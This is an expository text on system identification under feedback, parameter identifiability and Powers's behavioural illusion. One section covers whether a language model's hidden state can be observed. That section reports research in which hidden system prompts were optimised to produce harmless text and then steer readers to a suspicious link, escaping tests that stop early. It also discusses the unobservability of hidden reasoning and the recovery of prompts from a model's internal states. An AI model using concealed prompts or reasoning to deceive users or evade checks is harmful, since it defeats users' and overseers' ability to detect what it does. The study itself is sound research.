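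A parameter can be identifiable in principle even when the available data are insufficient to estimate it. Wieland and colleagues call a parameter *practically non-identifiable* if its confidence interval is infinite but would become finite with enough extra measurements of the same kind. They recommend a test that detects both this problem and structural non-identifiability. The investigator fixes the parameter at a series of values and, for each one, adjusts all the other parameters to fit the data as well as possible and records the quality of the fit. If the fit is equally good at every value, the parameter is structurally non-identifiable, and the investigator needs a different kind of measurement or a simpler model. If the fit worsens somewhat but never enough to rule out values in one direction, more data of the same kind should help.

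### Steps, pulses and richer signals

The choice of input also affects what the experimenter can learn. In theory, a single step input is enough to predict how a linear system that starts from rest will respond to any other input, because the slope of the step response is the response to a brief pulse, from which the experimenter can calculate the others. But the experimenter has to record the whole curve. In the cell process, a = 1 with bc = 6 and a = 2 with bc = 12 both settle at a reading of 6, so the final level alone gives only the ratio bc/a.

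For nonlinear systems, even the whole curve may not be enough. Sontag's example in which steps reveal nothing about the breakdown rate λ has these equations:

x′ = −λx + u²  
z′ = −λz + u  
y = x + u(a − z)

If *u* stays at a fixed level u₀, the equation for *x* is the equation for *z* multiplied by u₀, so *x* always equals u₀z. These two terms then cancel in the reading, leaving y = au₀.

The experimenter can avoid the problem with a pulse, setting the signal to 1 for one second and then switching it off. While the signal is on, the reading is *a*, as before. Once the signal is off, the term u(a − z) disappears and the reading equals *x*, which decays at rate λ. If λ is 1, the reading drops to 0.63 and then falls by 63 per cent each second. If λ is 2, it drops to 0.43 and then falls by 86 per cent each second.

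In a real cell, the two molecules would probably break down at slightly different rates, so the terms would not quite cancel and a step input would in principle reveal λ. But λ would affect the reading so little that, as Sontag notes, noise would make it practically impossible to estimate. Sontag also cites a theoretical result that a single randomly chosen input is generally enough for identification, which is a reason to probe with irregular signals. Under feedback, however, the experimenter may not be free to choose the signal.

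The timing of measurements also affects what they show. If a weight bobs on a spring once a second and a camera photographs it once a second, the weight is in the same place in every picture, so the pictures don't show how fast it is moving, or that it is moving at all. Kalman gives the general condition under which a sampling interval hides part of a system that continuous measurement would reveal. Close to such an interval, nothing is hidden in principle, but small errors in the data can cause large errors in the estimated parameters.

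### When visible text determines a language model's state

Language models write text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. In *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models*, Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2024) treated this process as a dynamical system and asked whether it is observable. (The title's "feelings" are state trajectories that the output doesn't show, under a definition adapted from the American Psychological Association's.) They took the state to be the *context window*, the last *c* tokens of text. At each step, the network turns the window into a list of scores, and a rule picks the next token from the scores. That token joins the window and the oldest one drops out.

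They prove that if the network and the rule are deterministic, the output after *t* steps determines the latest *t* tokens of the state, and after *c* steps, where *c* is the window length, it determines the whole state. This holds because every new token in the window was first an output. With a window of 1,000 tokens, an observer who never saw the prompt knows the full state once the model has written 1,000 tokens. By then the prompt has dropped out of the window, and the theorem gives no way to recover it. Someone who wrote the whole prompt knows the state from the start.

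The theorem depends on the state consisting of text and on the observer seeing every new token. If a model feeds lists of numbers back into itself instead of tokens, the theorem can fail. Liu and colleagues prove this by constructing a system whose output is the same whatever state it starts in. The construction does not show that trained models of this kind behave that way.

A hidden *system prompt*, which is text that the provider keeps in the model's context window but doesn't show the user, can put a model in a state that its outputs don't reveal. Liu and colleagues tested this on two models that are now old and small, GPT-2 (2019) and LLaMA-2-7B (2023). They gave each model 100 different hidden prompts of one token each, had it always pick the highest-scoring next token, and counted how many prompts led to the same visible text. Even after 100 tokens of output, the largest group with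 identical text contained 35 per cent of the hidden prompts for GPT-2 and 20 per cent for LLaMA-2. When each hidden prompt was instead an average of ten tokens' numerical codes, the figures were 70 and 15 per cent.

As in the cell experiments, a better input revealed more. With GPT-2 and 1,000 possible hidden tokens, optimising the user's prompt to make the outputs differ reduced the largest group to about 1 per cent. But the optimised prompt was a list of numbers fed straight into the network, so an ordinary user couldn't have typed it.

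The percentages are weak evidence about current services, where system prompts can be much longer and users can compare the answers to many questions. *GenCtrl* (2026) presents a toolkit for testing what outputs people can get from generative models, and more generally criticises theoretical work on such models for often relying on impractical assumptions.

A hidden prompt can also be designed to escape notice. In the published version of *Observability of Latent States in Generative AI Models* (2025), Liu and colleagues optimised hidden prompts to produce the same text as a harmless prompt up to a chosen point and then diverge. In one example, LLaMA-2 began a normal explanation of language models and then directed the reader to a suspicious link. As with Moore's machine with a counter, a test that stops before the text diverges will not detect the difference. Finding such a prompt took less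 than ten minutes on consumer graphics cards.

The theorem's conditions also fail when a provider hides the reasoning that a model writes before answering. The hidden tokens are part of the state and affect the answer, but the user has no record of them. A yes-or-no answer can sort the possible reasoning texts into only two groups, however many there are. The closest case that Liu and colleagues tested is a model with a hidden memory, updated at every step using the model's scores. The user knew the memory's initial contents but not how many of the top-scoring tokens it stored each time, which could be from 1 to 20. In the version that kept only the latest step, up to 80 per cent of the possibilities gave identical text for GPT-2 and 30 per cent for LLaMA-2. Hidden reasoning is much longer and more varied than this memory, so these figures don't measure how much a user can learn about it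 from an answer.

### Recovering a state with the weights known

Later work shows that a model's internal activity carries far more information about its prompt than the visible text does. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in standard transformer models, two different prompts almost surely produce different internal states at the last token. For any two prompts, the squared distance between these states is a smooth function of the weights, of a kind that is zero either everywhere or only on a set with no volume. The proof rules out the first possibility by constructing weights that separate the two prompts. Random starting weights therefore have zero probability of making the states coincide, and the paper also shows that ordinary training doesn't change this.

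The result assumes smooth activation functions and exact arithmetic, but real computers round numbers. Nikolaou and colleagues still found no two prompts with the same internal state in billions of comparisons on six models.

They also give an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt from the internal states at every position. Starting at the first position, it runs the network on candidate tokens until one reproduces the recorded state, then keeps that token and moves to the next position. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 20-token prompt takes at most a million trials, although there are 50,000²⁰ possible prompts. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), which studies the same problem in GPT-2, likewise treats the difficulty as how to compute the answer efficiently, since only one answer is correct.

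These findings are compatible with the hidden-prompt experiments. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how to extend the proof from internal states to the full list of next-token probabilities. For example, two hidden prompts might give "yes" probabilities of 0.60 and 0.55. An observer who sees the full list can tell the prompts apart, but a model that always picks the most probable token writes "yes" in both cases.

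Other designs keep a state that isn't text. Mabrok and Zafari (2025), in *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model*, studied Mamba models, which carry a list of numbers forward from token to token. These numbers follow equations like those at the start of this section, except that the matrices change with the input. Mabrok and Zafari calculated how strongly each token affects later states and outputs, and found that recent tokens had the most influence. A user who sees only the text can't do this calculation because it uses the model's internal matrices, but someone who has the weights and the complete text can find the hidden state by running the model again.

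All these ways of recovering a state require already knowing the mechanism. The prompt-recovery algorithm runs the network on each candidate token, so it can't be used without the weights. Even when it succeeds, it returns the prompt, which might be "17 + 25 =", not how the network adds. Liu and colleagues' theorem doesn't require the weights, but it holds for any deterministic network and any deterministic rule for picking tokens. It applies equally to a trained model and to a giant table that lists the next token for every possible window, so knowing the state can't show which of the two produced the text.

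## Identifying a system while it is under feedback control

Engineers often have to identify a system while a controller is setting its inputs. Linköping University's *Computer Exercises in System Identification* (2023) gives three reasons. Some systems are unstable without a controller. Others have built-in feedback that nobody can switch off without doing damage. Most often, the data come from normal operation in places such as factories and water treatment plants where switching off the controller would cost too much.

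Engineers call the system under study the *plant*, G. The controller, F, is part of the apparatus. The plant's input *u* and output *y* follow two equations:

y = Gu + v  
u = r − Fy

The noise *v* is everything else that affects the output, and *r* is an outside signal that the experimenter may add to the input. Suppose the plant is a house with a heater whose power changes gradually with the room temperature. Then *u* is the heater's power, *y* is the temperature, *v* is the effect of the weather, and F is how far the controller turns the heater down for each degree of warming. Someone who turns the dial changes *r*. (In studies of behaviour the roles are usually reversed, with the organism as the controller and its surroundings as the plant.)

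Feedback makes the input depend on the noise. For example, when a cold wind lowers the temperature, the controller raises the heating power. Most methods for open-loop data assume that the input is independent of the noise, which is false here.

### An estimate that describes the controller

One of those methods, *spectral analysis*, estimates G separately at each frequency. A signal's spectrum, written Φ, gives its power at each frequency, and the cross-spectrum of two signals measures how closely they vary together. The estimate is the cross-spectrum of output and input, Φyu, divided by the input's spectrum, Φu. In open loop the noise averages out and the estimate tends to G.

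To see what happens in closed loop, solve the two equations for *y* and *u*:

y = S(Gr + v)  
u = S(r − Fv)  
where S = 1/(1 + GF)

At each frequency, G, F and S are complex numbers, which give both the amplification and the shift in timing. F* is the complex conjugate of F, meaning F with the sign of its imaginary part reversed. If *r* and *v* are independent, their products average to zero, which leaves

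Φyu = |S|²(GΦr − F*Φv)  
Φu = |S|²(Φr + |F|²Φv)

The factor |S|² cancels, so with more and more data the estimate tends to

(GΦr − F*Φv) / (Φr + |F|²Φv)

A lecture slide in Enqvist's *Modeling and Learning for Dynamical Systems* gives this limit, but with a minus sign in the denominator. The sign should be a plus, because the denominator is proportional to the input's power and can't be negative.

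Since F* equals |F|²/F, the limit is a weighted average of G and −1/F. The weights, Φr and |F|²Φv, are the shares of the input that come from the outside signal and from the noise. Without an outside signal, only −1/F is left, so the engineer has measured the negative inverse of the controller instead of the plant. *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop* (Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström, 1976) uses this case as its first example of what can go wrong.

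Suppose that at some frequency G = 2, F = 0.5 and Φv = 1. The estimate then depends on the strength of the outside signal:

| Φr | Estimate of G (true value 2) |
|---|---|
| 0 | −2 |
| 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.2 |
| 9 | 1.89 |
| 50 | 1.98 |

In the first row, even the sign of the estimate is wrong. The heater works hardest when the room is coldest, so an engineer who trusted the estimate would conclude that heating cools the house. In the second row, the two influences cancel and the heater seems to do nothing, just as the accelerator seems to have no effect on a car's speed when the driver keeps it steady over hills. The outside signal needs about 50 times the power of the noise to bring the estimate within 1 per cent of the true value.

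A longer record reduces the estimate's random error but does not remove its bias. In a Linköping University exercise, students apply spectral analysis to 10,000 measurements from a closed loop. At fine frequency resolution, the noise and the feedback produce a peak in the estimate that the true system lacks. The stated uncertainty around the peak is low because it covers only random error. The students can tell that the peak is spurious because they can compare the estimate with the true system.

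### Two unknowns that appear only as a sum

Spectral analysis takes no account of which signal acts first. An engineer can rule out the answer −1/F by fitting a model in which the input affects only later outputs, but this isn't always enough. Take a plant that follows

y(t) + a y(t−1) = b u(t−1) + e(t)

where *e(t)* is fresh noise at each time step, and suppose that the controller sets u(t) = −f y(t) with no outside signal. Substituting for *u* gives

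y(t) = −(a + bf) y(t−1) + e(t)

The record determines the sum *a* + *bf*, but not *a* or *b* individually. If *a* = −0.8, *b* = 1 and *f* = 0.5, the sum is −0.3. The pairs (*a*, *b*) = (−0.3, 0) and (−1.3, 2) give the same sum, so they fit the data equally well.

These pairs describe very different plants. With the true pair, a disturbance shrinks by 20 per cent at each step once the controller is off. With (−0.3, 0) it shrinks by 70 per cent a step, and the input has no effect. With (−1.3, 2) it grows by 30 per cent a step, and is nearly 14 times its original size after ten steps. So an engineer could not tell from this record whether it was safe to switch off the controller.

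Gustavsson and colleagues point out that knowing *f* doesn't help determine *a* and *b*. The controller makes u(t−1) + f y(t−1) equal to zero at every step, so adding any multiple of that expression to the plant's equation doesn't change its predictions. Each multiple gives another pair of values for *a* and *b* that fits the data. Knowing *a* from some other source would help, because *b* could then be calculated from the sum.

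A second controller setting also solves the problem. If the engineer changes *f* to 0.2 for part of the experiment, the data from that part give a + 0.2b = −0.6. The earlier part gave a + 0.5b = −0.3. Subtracting the new equation from the earlier one gives 0.3b = 0.3, so b = 1 and a = −0.8. The rival pairs predicted sums of −0.3 and −0.9 at the new setting, so the data exclude both. The lecture notes *Identification of Closed Loop Systems* (2005) prove that any two different settings of this controller give a unique answer.

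With a finite record, the error in *b* depends on how much the two settings differ. If each sum is uncertain by 0.01, the error can reach 0.07 with settings of 0.5 and 0.2, and 2 with settings of 0.5 and 0.49.

For plants with several inputs and outputs, Gustavsson and colleagues show that the number of controller settings must be at least one plus the ratio of inputs to outputs. A plant with three inputs and one output therefore needs at least four. Alternatively, the engineer can add an independent outside signal to each input. One setting is then enough with any linear controller, provided the signals are varied enough and the loop contains a delay.

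Sometimes a single setting is enough even without an outside signal. Suppose the controller reacts one step late, so that u(t) = −f y(t−1). The loop then follows

y(t) = −a y(t−1) − bf y(t−2) + e(t)

and *a* and *bf* appear in separate terms. The engineer can read *f* off the recorded signals and work out *b*. Söderström, Gustavsson and Ljung (1975), in *Identifiability conditions for linear systems operating in closed loop*, derived the exact conditions for cases like this, with one input, one output and a fixed, noise-free linear controller. Roughly, the controller has to be complex enough compared with the plant.

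But this solution requires knowing that the plant has no y(t−2) term of its own. If it might have one, an experimenter can't tell from the data how much of that term comes from the plant and how much from the controller. Gustavsson and colleagues prove more generally that, with such a controller and no outside signal, nobody can check afterwards from the same data whether the system was identifiable. The experimenter has to know the plant's complexity in advance, much as someone testing an automaton needs a bound on its number of states.

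### The direct method

Engineers have three main ways of identifying a plant in closed loop. The *direct* method uses only the plant's input *u* and output *y*, and treats them as if they came from an open loop. It is usually a prediction-error method, in which each candidate model predicts every output from earlier inputs and outputs, and the engineer chooses the model with the smallest average squared error.

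Identification can work under feedback when the loop contains a delay. Andersen (2026), in *Prediction Error Method for Identification of Subnetworks of Dynamical Systems*, explains that the delay stops the current prediction error from travelling round the loop in time to affect the input used to predict the same output. The error remaining after a correct prediction is then unrelated to everything used to make that prediction.

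The engineer doesn't need to know the controller or measure *r*, and the controller may be complicated or change over time. But the data must be informative, which the single fixed controller in the example above did not ensure. The model must also describe both the plant and the noise correctly, because a wrong noise model usually harms the plant estimate in closed loop, though it often doesn't in open loop.

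Suppose, for example, that the plant is y(t) = u(t−1) + v(t), where the noise v(t) = e(t) + 0.8e(t−1) partly carries over from one step to the next. The controller sets u(t) = r(t) − 0.5y(t), where *r* and *e* are independent random signals of variance 1. An engineer who assumes that the noise is independent from step to step fits y(t) = b u(t−1) by least squares. With unlimited data, the estimate of *b* settles at about 0.75, although the true value is 1. A positive e(t−1) raises y(t) through the carry-over and lowers u(t−1) through the controller, so the fit underestimates the effect of the input. The estimate would be 1 if the same fit were done in open loop, or if the closed-loop model included the carry-over.

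Enqvist demonstrates this with 10,000 samples from a simple closed loop. A model with the right form for the plant but no noise model gives a biased result, and adding the right noise model makes it accurate. An engineer who doesn't know the form of the noise can fit a large general-purpose model and then simplify it. Enqvist's large model, with 150 coefficients, was fairly close to the true system, and reducing it to the correct size brought it closer. The bias is also small at frequencies where little of the input comes from the feedback, or where the noise is weak compared with the input.

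In a network of systems, every part may be in a feedback loop with the others. *Informativity and Identifiability for Identification of Networks of Dynamical Systems* (Andersen, 2026) gives a condition that is sufficient, in all but exceptional cases, for data from such a network to be informative. Roughly, the external signals must vary independently of one another at all frequencies and reach the signals used for prediction in enough independent ways.

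### The indirect method

The *indirect* method starts from the outside signal. Since *r* is independent of the noise, finding the response from *r* to *y* is an ordinary open-loop problem, and any open-loop method will do. That response is

T = G/(1 + GF)

and an engineer who knows F can solve for the plant:

G = T/(1 − TF)

With G = 2 and F = 0.5, the measured response is 1 and the formula returns 2. A simplified noise model does not cause an error here, but the engineer has to measure *r* and know what the controller actually does. If F is 0.5 and the engineer thinks it is 0.6, the formula gives 2.5. Enqvist mentions saturation as one source of such errors, since a real controller has physical limits, such as a valve that is already fully open, that its design equation may leave out.

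The method also becomes inaccurate when control is good. Suppose G = 200, with F still 0.5. The response from *r* to *y* is then 1.980, and doubling G to 400 raises it only to 1.990. Both values are close to 1/F = 2 because a strong loop makes the output follow the outside signal almost regardless of the plant. If the engineer's measurement of T is 1 per cent too low, the formula gives 99 instead of 200, and if it is 1 per cent too high, the denominator is zero and the formula gives no value for G.

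*Small Noise Analysis of Non-Parametric Closed-Loop Identification* (Abdalmoaty and Smith, 2024) shows that this problem also affects the other two methods when the plant is estimated separately at each frequency. All three methods then divide one noisy estimate by another, and all are inaccurate at frequencies where the loop gain (the factor by which a small change is multiplied in one trip round the loop) is large. For any finite record, the variance of the estimates may be infinite, because the denominator can come arbitrarily close to zero. Taking a geometric average of the estimates from two or more experiments generally makes the variance finite, but taking an ordinary average does not.

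A fitted model can also be inconsistent with the experiment that produced it, because the controller that kept the real plant stable might not stabilise the model. Srivastava, Yin and colleagues avoid this for linear systems in *A Dual System-Level Parameterization for Identification from Closed-Loop Data* by searching only among plants that the known controller would stabilise. In the earlier example with f = 0.5, this would leave only pairs for which a + bf is between −1 and 1.

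### The joint input-output method

The *joint input-output* method treats both *u* and *y* as outputs of the whole loop. The response from *r* to *y* is SG and the response from *r* to *u* is S, so the engineer can find G by dividing the first by the second, without knowing the controller. In the example with G = 2 and F = 0.5, the responses are 1 and 0.5, so their ratio is 2. With spectra, the engineer divides Φyr by Φur. As the amount of data grows, this ratio tends to 2 for any outside signal with some power at that frequency, including the one for which ordinary spectral analysis gave 1.2.

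In a *two-stage* version, the engineer first estimates the response from *r* to *u* and uses it to calculate what the input would have been without noise. The engineer then fits a model of the plant to this noise-free input and the recorded output. Enqvist notes that both versions typically give less precise estimates than a direct method with a correct noise model.

Both also require a measurement of *r*, which may not exist. *Identifiability of Linear Stochastic Systems Operating Under Linear Feedback* (Anderson and Gevers, 1982) considers a case in which the controller is unknown, as with a human operator, and the experimenter can't add a test signal. Random variation in the controller's behaviour can then take the place of *r*. The joint method models *u* and *y* together as the result of two unseen noise sources, one in the plant and one in the controller, and derives both the plant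 and the controller from that model.

Many combinations of plant, controller and noise produce the same joint spectrum. For example, if *u* and *y* tend to jump in the same time step, the plant may have responded at once to the controller, or the controller to the plant. Anderson and Gevers choose between the combinations using prior knowledge about where the delays are and whether the two noise sources are related. They also compare the joint method with the direct method, which allows the controller to change over time but requires the engineer to choose the model's form in advance. The joint method doesn't need that choice, but it requires a fixed linear controller.

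### Nonlinear plants

Most of this theory is for linear systems. *Neural Identification of Feedback-Stabilized Nonlinear Systems* (Boroujeni, Meroi and colleagues, 2025) extends the indirect method to nonlinear ones. Its model of the plant combines a copy of the known controller with a trainable neural network that is always stable. When the real controller is connected to this model and there is no noise, the copy cancels the controller, leaving only the network's response to *r*. The network can therefore be trained directly on *r* and *y*, and combining it with the copy of the controller gives a model of the plant. Like the real plant, this model can be unstable on its own but stable under the controller.

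In one simulation, the plant squared its state and added one at every step, so its state quickly diverged without a controller. The model's outputs also diverged within five steps, and the model followed the true system closely when the controller was on.

*Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (Meroi, Boroujeni and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on another unstable plant, training each one 40 times. The known controller stabilised all the models from the new indirect method, but failed to stabilise 25 per cent of those from an ordinary neural network trained by the direct method. The direct models that it could stabilise were stable even without a controller, so they had missed the plant's main feature, its instability.

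This seems to conflict with Enqvist's statement that the direct method can handle unstable systems, but the models had different prediction tasks. Enqvist's prediction-error method uses the measured output to correct its predictions at every step. The neural networks had to simulate the whole record from the inputs alone. In this plant, any small error at least triples with each step, so after ten steps it is at least 59,000 times as large.

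The second test used a simulated robot that is stable without a controller. Meroi and colleagues scored the models on a scale where 100 is a perfect fit and zero is no better than always guessing the average. When the standard deviation of noise that carried over between steps increased from 0.1 to 2, a direct method's score fell from 82.9 to −7.0, while the indirect method's fell from 86.7 to 60.9. With a weak outside signal and no noise, the same direct method scored −28 when the controller was off, although its model had passed the test with the controller on. A good fit under the controller used during data collection is therefore weak evidence about the plant itself.

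The indirect method has its own bias in nonlinear systems. If part of the loop squares a signal, noise no longer averages out, because the average of (*r* + *v*)² is *r*² plus the variance of *v*. The 2025 paper described the method as eliminating the problem of input noise, based on a linear approximation, which the 2026 paper corrects. The remaining bias shrinks with the square of the noise level, so halving the noise cuts it to about a quarter, but it disappears only in the linear case. All these tests were simulations in which the experimenters knew the controller exactly.

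*Sparse and nonparametric estimation of equations governing dynamical systems* (2025) addresses the case where the feedback law is unknown. The method was tested on the Lorenz system, a set of three equations known for chaotic behaviour, with feedback added to the second equation. The feedback was proportional to the sine of the sum of the three variables. From simulated data, the method recovered both the system's equations and the shape of the feedback.

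The method could separate the system from the feedback because it fitted the system with a few simple polynomial terms and the feedback with a smooth curve. If the feedback had been proportional to the sum itself, it would have added three polynomial terms to the second equation, and no analysis of the data could have determined whether those terms came from the system or the feedback.

### Experiments with the controller on

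A system can still be identified under feedback, but this requires additional knowledge or changes to the experiment. Gustavsson and colleagues compare two experiments on a fully loaded supertanker of 255,000 tonnes deadweight in the Indian Ocean, meant to find how the ship's heading responds to the rudder. One ran for 78 minutes in open loop. The other ran for 59 minutes with a controller steering the ship and an extra signal added to the rudder. The weather and loading were about the same in both.

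The two models had similar parameters and estimated accuracy. Both had one slowly growing mode, which fits the prior knowledge that such ships can be unstable under certain loads. With the controller on, the variance of the heading was only about a quarter as large, so the ship stayed closer to its course while the data provided comparable information.

In a laboratory test, the system to be identified was a ball rolling along a bar tilted by a motor. An open-loop experiment was impossible because the ball would quickly have rolled off. With a controller on and the target position varying, 20 seconds of data gave a model that agreed with basic physics over a wide range of frequencies but was poor at very low ones.

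Feedback can even make an experiment more accurate than an open-loop one when the output's variance is limited, as Söderström, Ljung and Gustavsson (1975) showed in *On the Accuracy Problem in Identification*. For example, suppose the plant with a = −0.8 and b = 1 has noise of variance 1, and the output's variance must not exceed 3. Without a controller, noise alone gives the output a variance of 2.78, which leaves only 0.22 for the effects of a test signal. A controller with f = 0.8 cancels the carry-over from one step to the next, which reduces the variance due to noise to 1 and leaves 2 for the test signal. Gustavsson and colleagues found that for first-order plants like this one, except in a degenerate case, no open-loop input does as well as the best closed-loop experiment.

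The best controller for this purpose is the one that minimises the output's variance, but designing it requires knowing the plant, which the experiment is meant to identify. As a practical compromise, Gustavsson and colleagues suggest using what is already known to design a controller that keeps the output as steady as possible, then adding a test signal until the output varies as much as the limit allows.

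## When a stimulus-response curve describes the environment

A psychologist who studies an organism under feedback usually doesn't know how the controller works. The psychologist changes something in the organism's surroundings, records what the organism does, and plots the response against the change. In 1978, Powers worked out when the resulting curve describes the organism and when, like the heating log, it describes the surroundings.

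### Deriving the behavioural illusion

Powers treats the organism as a link between two physical quantities outside it. The input quantity, qi, is something the organism senses, such as the position of an image on its retina. The output quantity, qo, is something its actions change, such as the angle of its head. A third quantity, qd, disturbs the input from outside. Two equations connect them:

qo = f(qi)  
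qi = g(qo) + h(qd)

The function f describes the organism, g is the feedback function, and h gives the effect of the disturbance on the input.

If the output has no effect on the input (the open-loop case), g is zero and the equations reduce to qo = f(h(qd)). An experimenter who knows h can then find f by varying the disturbance and recording the output, so a stimulus-response curve does describe the organism.

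To solve the equations with feedback, measure every change from the undisturbed state, in which h(qd) is zero. Let U be the change in output divided by the change in input that produced it, and let V be the change in input that the feedback causes, divided by the change in output. If f and g are curved, U and V vary with the size of the disturbance, so the argument doesn't require straight lines. The two equations become

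change in qo = U × (change in qi)  
change in qi = V × (change in qo) + h(qd)

Substituting each into the other gives

change in qi = h(qd) / (1 − UV)  
V × (change in qo) = h(qd) × UV / (1 − UV)

The product UV is the loop gain. As it becomes more negative, UV/(1 − UV) approaches −1, so the feedback cancels the disturbance and the input hardly moves. If Q is the undisturbed value of the input, then in the limit g(qo) = Q − h(qd), and therefore

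qo = g⁻¹(Q − h(qd))

where g⁻¹ is the inverse of the feedback function. The organism's function f has dropped out, and all that remains of the organism is Q, which is close to its reference value when the loop gain is large.

In the simplest case, all three functions are straight lines, Q is zero and h has a slope of 1. The response per unit of disturbance is then U/(1 − UV):

| Slope of f (U) | Slope of g (V) | Response per unit of disturbance | Change left in the input |
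|---|---|---|---|
| −30 | 1 | −0.968 | 0.032 |
| −300 | 1 | −0.997 | 0.003 |
| −30 | 2 | −0.492 | 0.016 |

Making the organism ten times as sensitive changes the response by only 3 per cent, while doubling the slope of the feedback function nearly halves the response. With the feedback loop open, the first two organisms would have given responses of −30 and −300.

In the heated house, each watt warms the sensor by 1/200 of a degree, and the slope of the log is the inverse of that, 200 watts per degree. The estimate −1/F from the previous section is similar, because that record also gave the inverse of the other half of the loop.

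The derivation has four premises. The loop must be stable, so that it settles after a disturbance. Its gain must be large and negative. The reference value must stay constant throughout the measurements, because Q appears in the result. The disturbance must change slowly enough for the loop to keep up, because the equations leave out time.

Powers expected most behaviour to meet the condition that loop gain be large and negative. Organisms react to small changes in what they sense, and their actions strongly affect what they sense, so the gain should be large. A large positive gain would make behaviour run away, which rarely happens, so the sign should be negative. This argument supports the sign better than the size. With a loop gain of −3, the response is −0.75, and doubling the organism's slope changes it to −0.86, a difference that an ordinary experiment could detect.

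### A bird and a lever

Powers gives the example of a bird that can't move its eyes in its head. When a bug crosses its view, the bird turns its head to follow. On an open-loop account, the bug's image excites the retina, and the nervous system drives the neck muscles so precisely that the head turns exactly as far as the bug moves. But if the head follows perfectly, the image stays in one place on the retina, and the supposed cause of the movement disappears.

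A degree of head turn shifts the image as far as a degree of bug movement, in the opposite direction. Any bird that keeps the image still therefore has to turn its head one degree for every degree the bug moves. The straight line on the experimenter's graph comes from geometrical optics. The bird's own function f could be curved, or change from day to day, without visibly bending the line.

The second example is a standard experiment in which an animal gets one food pellet for every *n* presses of a lever. Powers takes the rate of pellets as the input and the rate of pressing as the output, so the feedback function is division by *n*. If the animal keeps its supply at two pellets a minute, it presses 20 times a minute when *n* is 10 and 100 times a minute when *n* is 50. It is only keeping its food supply constant, but a researcher might conclude that a harder schedule makes the animal more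 energetic.

Free pellets act as a disturbance. If the experimenter adds one every two minutes, the animal needs to earn only 1.5 a minute, so at ten presses a pellet its rate drops to 15 presses a minute. When the free pellets reach two a minute, it should stop pressing. Powers notes that animals are known to press faster as the ratio rises and to press less when given free food, both as predicted. But the paper gives no measured rates, so the example supports the direction of the effects better than the exact proportions.

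### Tracking a disturbed cursor

To test the theory quantitatively, Powers ran a series of tracking experiments on people. A practised subject sat at a screen and held a stick that pivoted near the elbow. A short bar of light, the cursor, moved up and down over a fixed grid of dots. Sixty times a second, a computer set the cursor's position to the sum of the stick's position and a smoothly varying random number. The subject could see this disturbance only through its effect on the cursor.

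Earlier versions of the experiment used regular waves as the disturbance, until a critic suggested that subjects were memorising them. Powers then switched to random disturbances, with a different pattern in every run. Each run began with no disturbance, to measure where the subject held the cursor. The disturbance then typically lasted 60 seconds.

In experiment 1, subjects held the cursor level with the centre row of dots. The cursor typically strayed by about 2 per cent of full scale, and the handle's movements were a mirror image of the disturbance. For most practised subjects, the best-fitting simulations had a loop gain with a magnitude of at least 30. In experiment 2, subjects chose a different cursor position and held it equally well. Since the apparatus was the same, the subjects must have set the position themselves.

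In Experiment 3, the subject had to move the cursor in a slow rhythm. Without a disturbance, the handle moved in the same rhythm. Once the disturbance began, the cursor kept its rhythm while the handle made large irregular movements. Powers judged by eye that the cursor kept its rhythm, and called this method inadequate for serious work. Still, an observer who recorded only the hand would have seen much less order than the subject was producing on the screen.

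Experiment 4 directly tested the behavioural illusion. Subjects again held the cursor at the centre, but the computer now passed the handle's position *x* through a cubic feedback function, g(x) = Ax + Bx³. The effect per unit of handle movement was three times as large at the edge of the screen as at the centre. If the handle runs from −1 to 1, one such function is x + 2x³, which shifts the cursor by 0.75 at half range and by 3 at full range. The subject therefore has to move the handle only twice as far to cancel a disturbance four times as large.

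The data followed the inverse of the cubic, and the cursor still strayed by only about 2 per cent of full scale. Most subjects noticed no difference. The computer program caused the bend in the curve, but a researcher who had only the disturbance and the handle movements might have reported that people respond too weakly to large stimuli, and looked for the cause in the eye or the muscles.

In a more extreme version, the slope of the cubic was reversed near the centre, so moving the handle there made the error worse. Some subjects complained that the handle was broken, but they controlled the cursor as well as the others. They skipped quickly across the reversed region and followed the inverse function elsewhere. A computer simulation did the same, whether its organism function was straight or curved.

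In these experiments, the handle's correlation with the disturbance was normally above 0.99 in absolute value, while the controlled cursor's correlation with either the handle or the disturbance was normally below 0.1. Kennaway's simulated controller showed the same pattern. A standard analysis of the experiments would also have rejected the cursor as a cause of the subjects' behaviour.

### Traces of the organism in the record

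The response to a slow disturbance reveals little about f, but other parts of the record reveal more, such as the small change left in the input. In the table above, the organisms with slopes of −30 and −300 differ by 3 per cent in their responses and almost tenfold in this remaining error. An experimenter who can measure the cursor precisely enough can therefore tell them apart, though in practice the subject's unsteadiness may hide the difference.

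If the handle's position had been a fixed multiple of the cursor's error, as in the linear example, the correlation between cursor and handle would have been −1. Random variation in the subject's perception or movement could explain why it was low instead. So could a controller that moves the handle at a *speed* proportional to the error, because a handle's speed and position are nearly uncorrelated over a long run. Powers thought the data suggested this kind of controller, but did not try to establish it.

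When the loop gain is too small, the organism's properties appear in the response itself. This could easily happen in the lever experiment. Suppose an animal presses 100 times a minute for each pellet a minute by which its supply falls short of two. Since each press brings only 1/*n* of a pellet, the loop gain is −100/*n*, and control gets worse as the schedule gets harder:

| Presses per pellet | Loop gain | Presses a minute | Presses a minute under perfect control |
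|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −10 | 18 | 20 |
| 50 | −2 | 67 | 100 |
| 1,000 | −0.1 | 182 | 2,000 |

On easy schedules, the animal's pressing rate mostly reflects the schedule and the amount of food it seeks. On hard ones, the rate approaches 200 presses a minute, a ceiling that depends on how strongly the animal reacts to a shortage.

The reference value is also a property of the organism. If an animal becomes less hungry during a session and seeks one pellet a minute instead of two, it will halve its pressing even though nothing in the box has changed. Powers complained that standard tracking studies hide this property. The experimenter tells the subject where to hold the cursor and then counts any distance from that point as error, so a subject who deliberately held the cursor slightly above it would look inaccurate.

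Organisms also differ in which quantity they control. A bird that ignores the bug and keeps a branch in view will produce a different record, even though the optics are the same. The feedback function gives the output needed to hold a particular input steady, but it doesn't determine which input the organism controls. Two of Powers's later experiments examined this choice.

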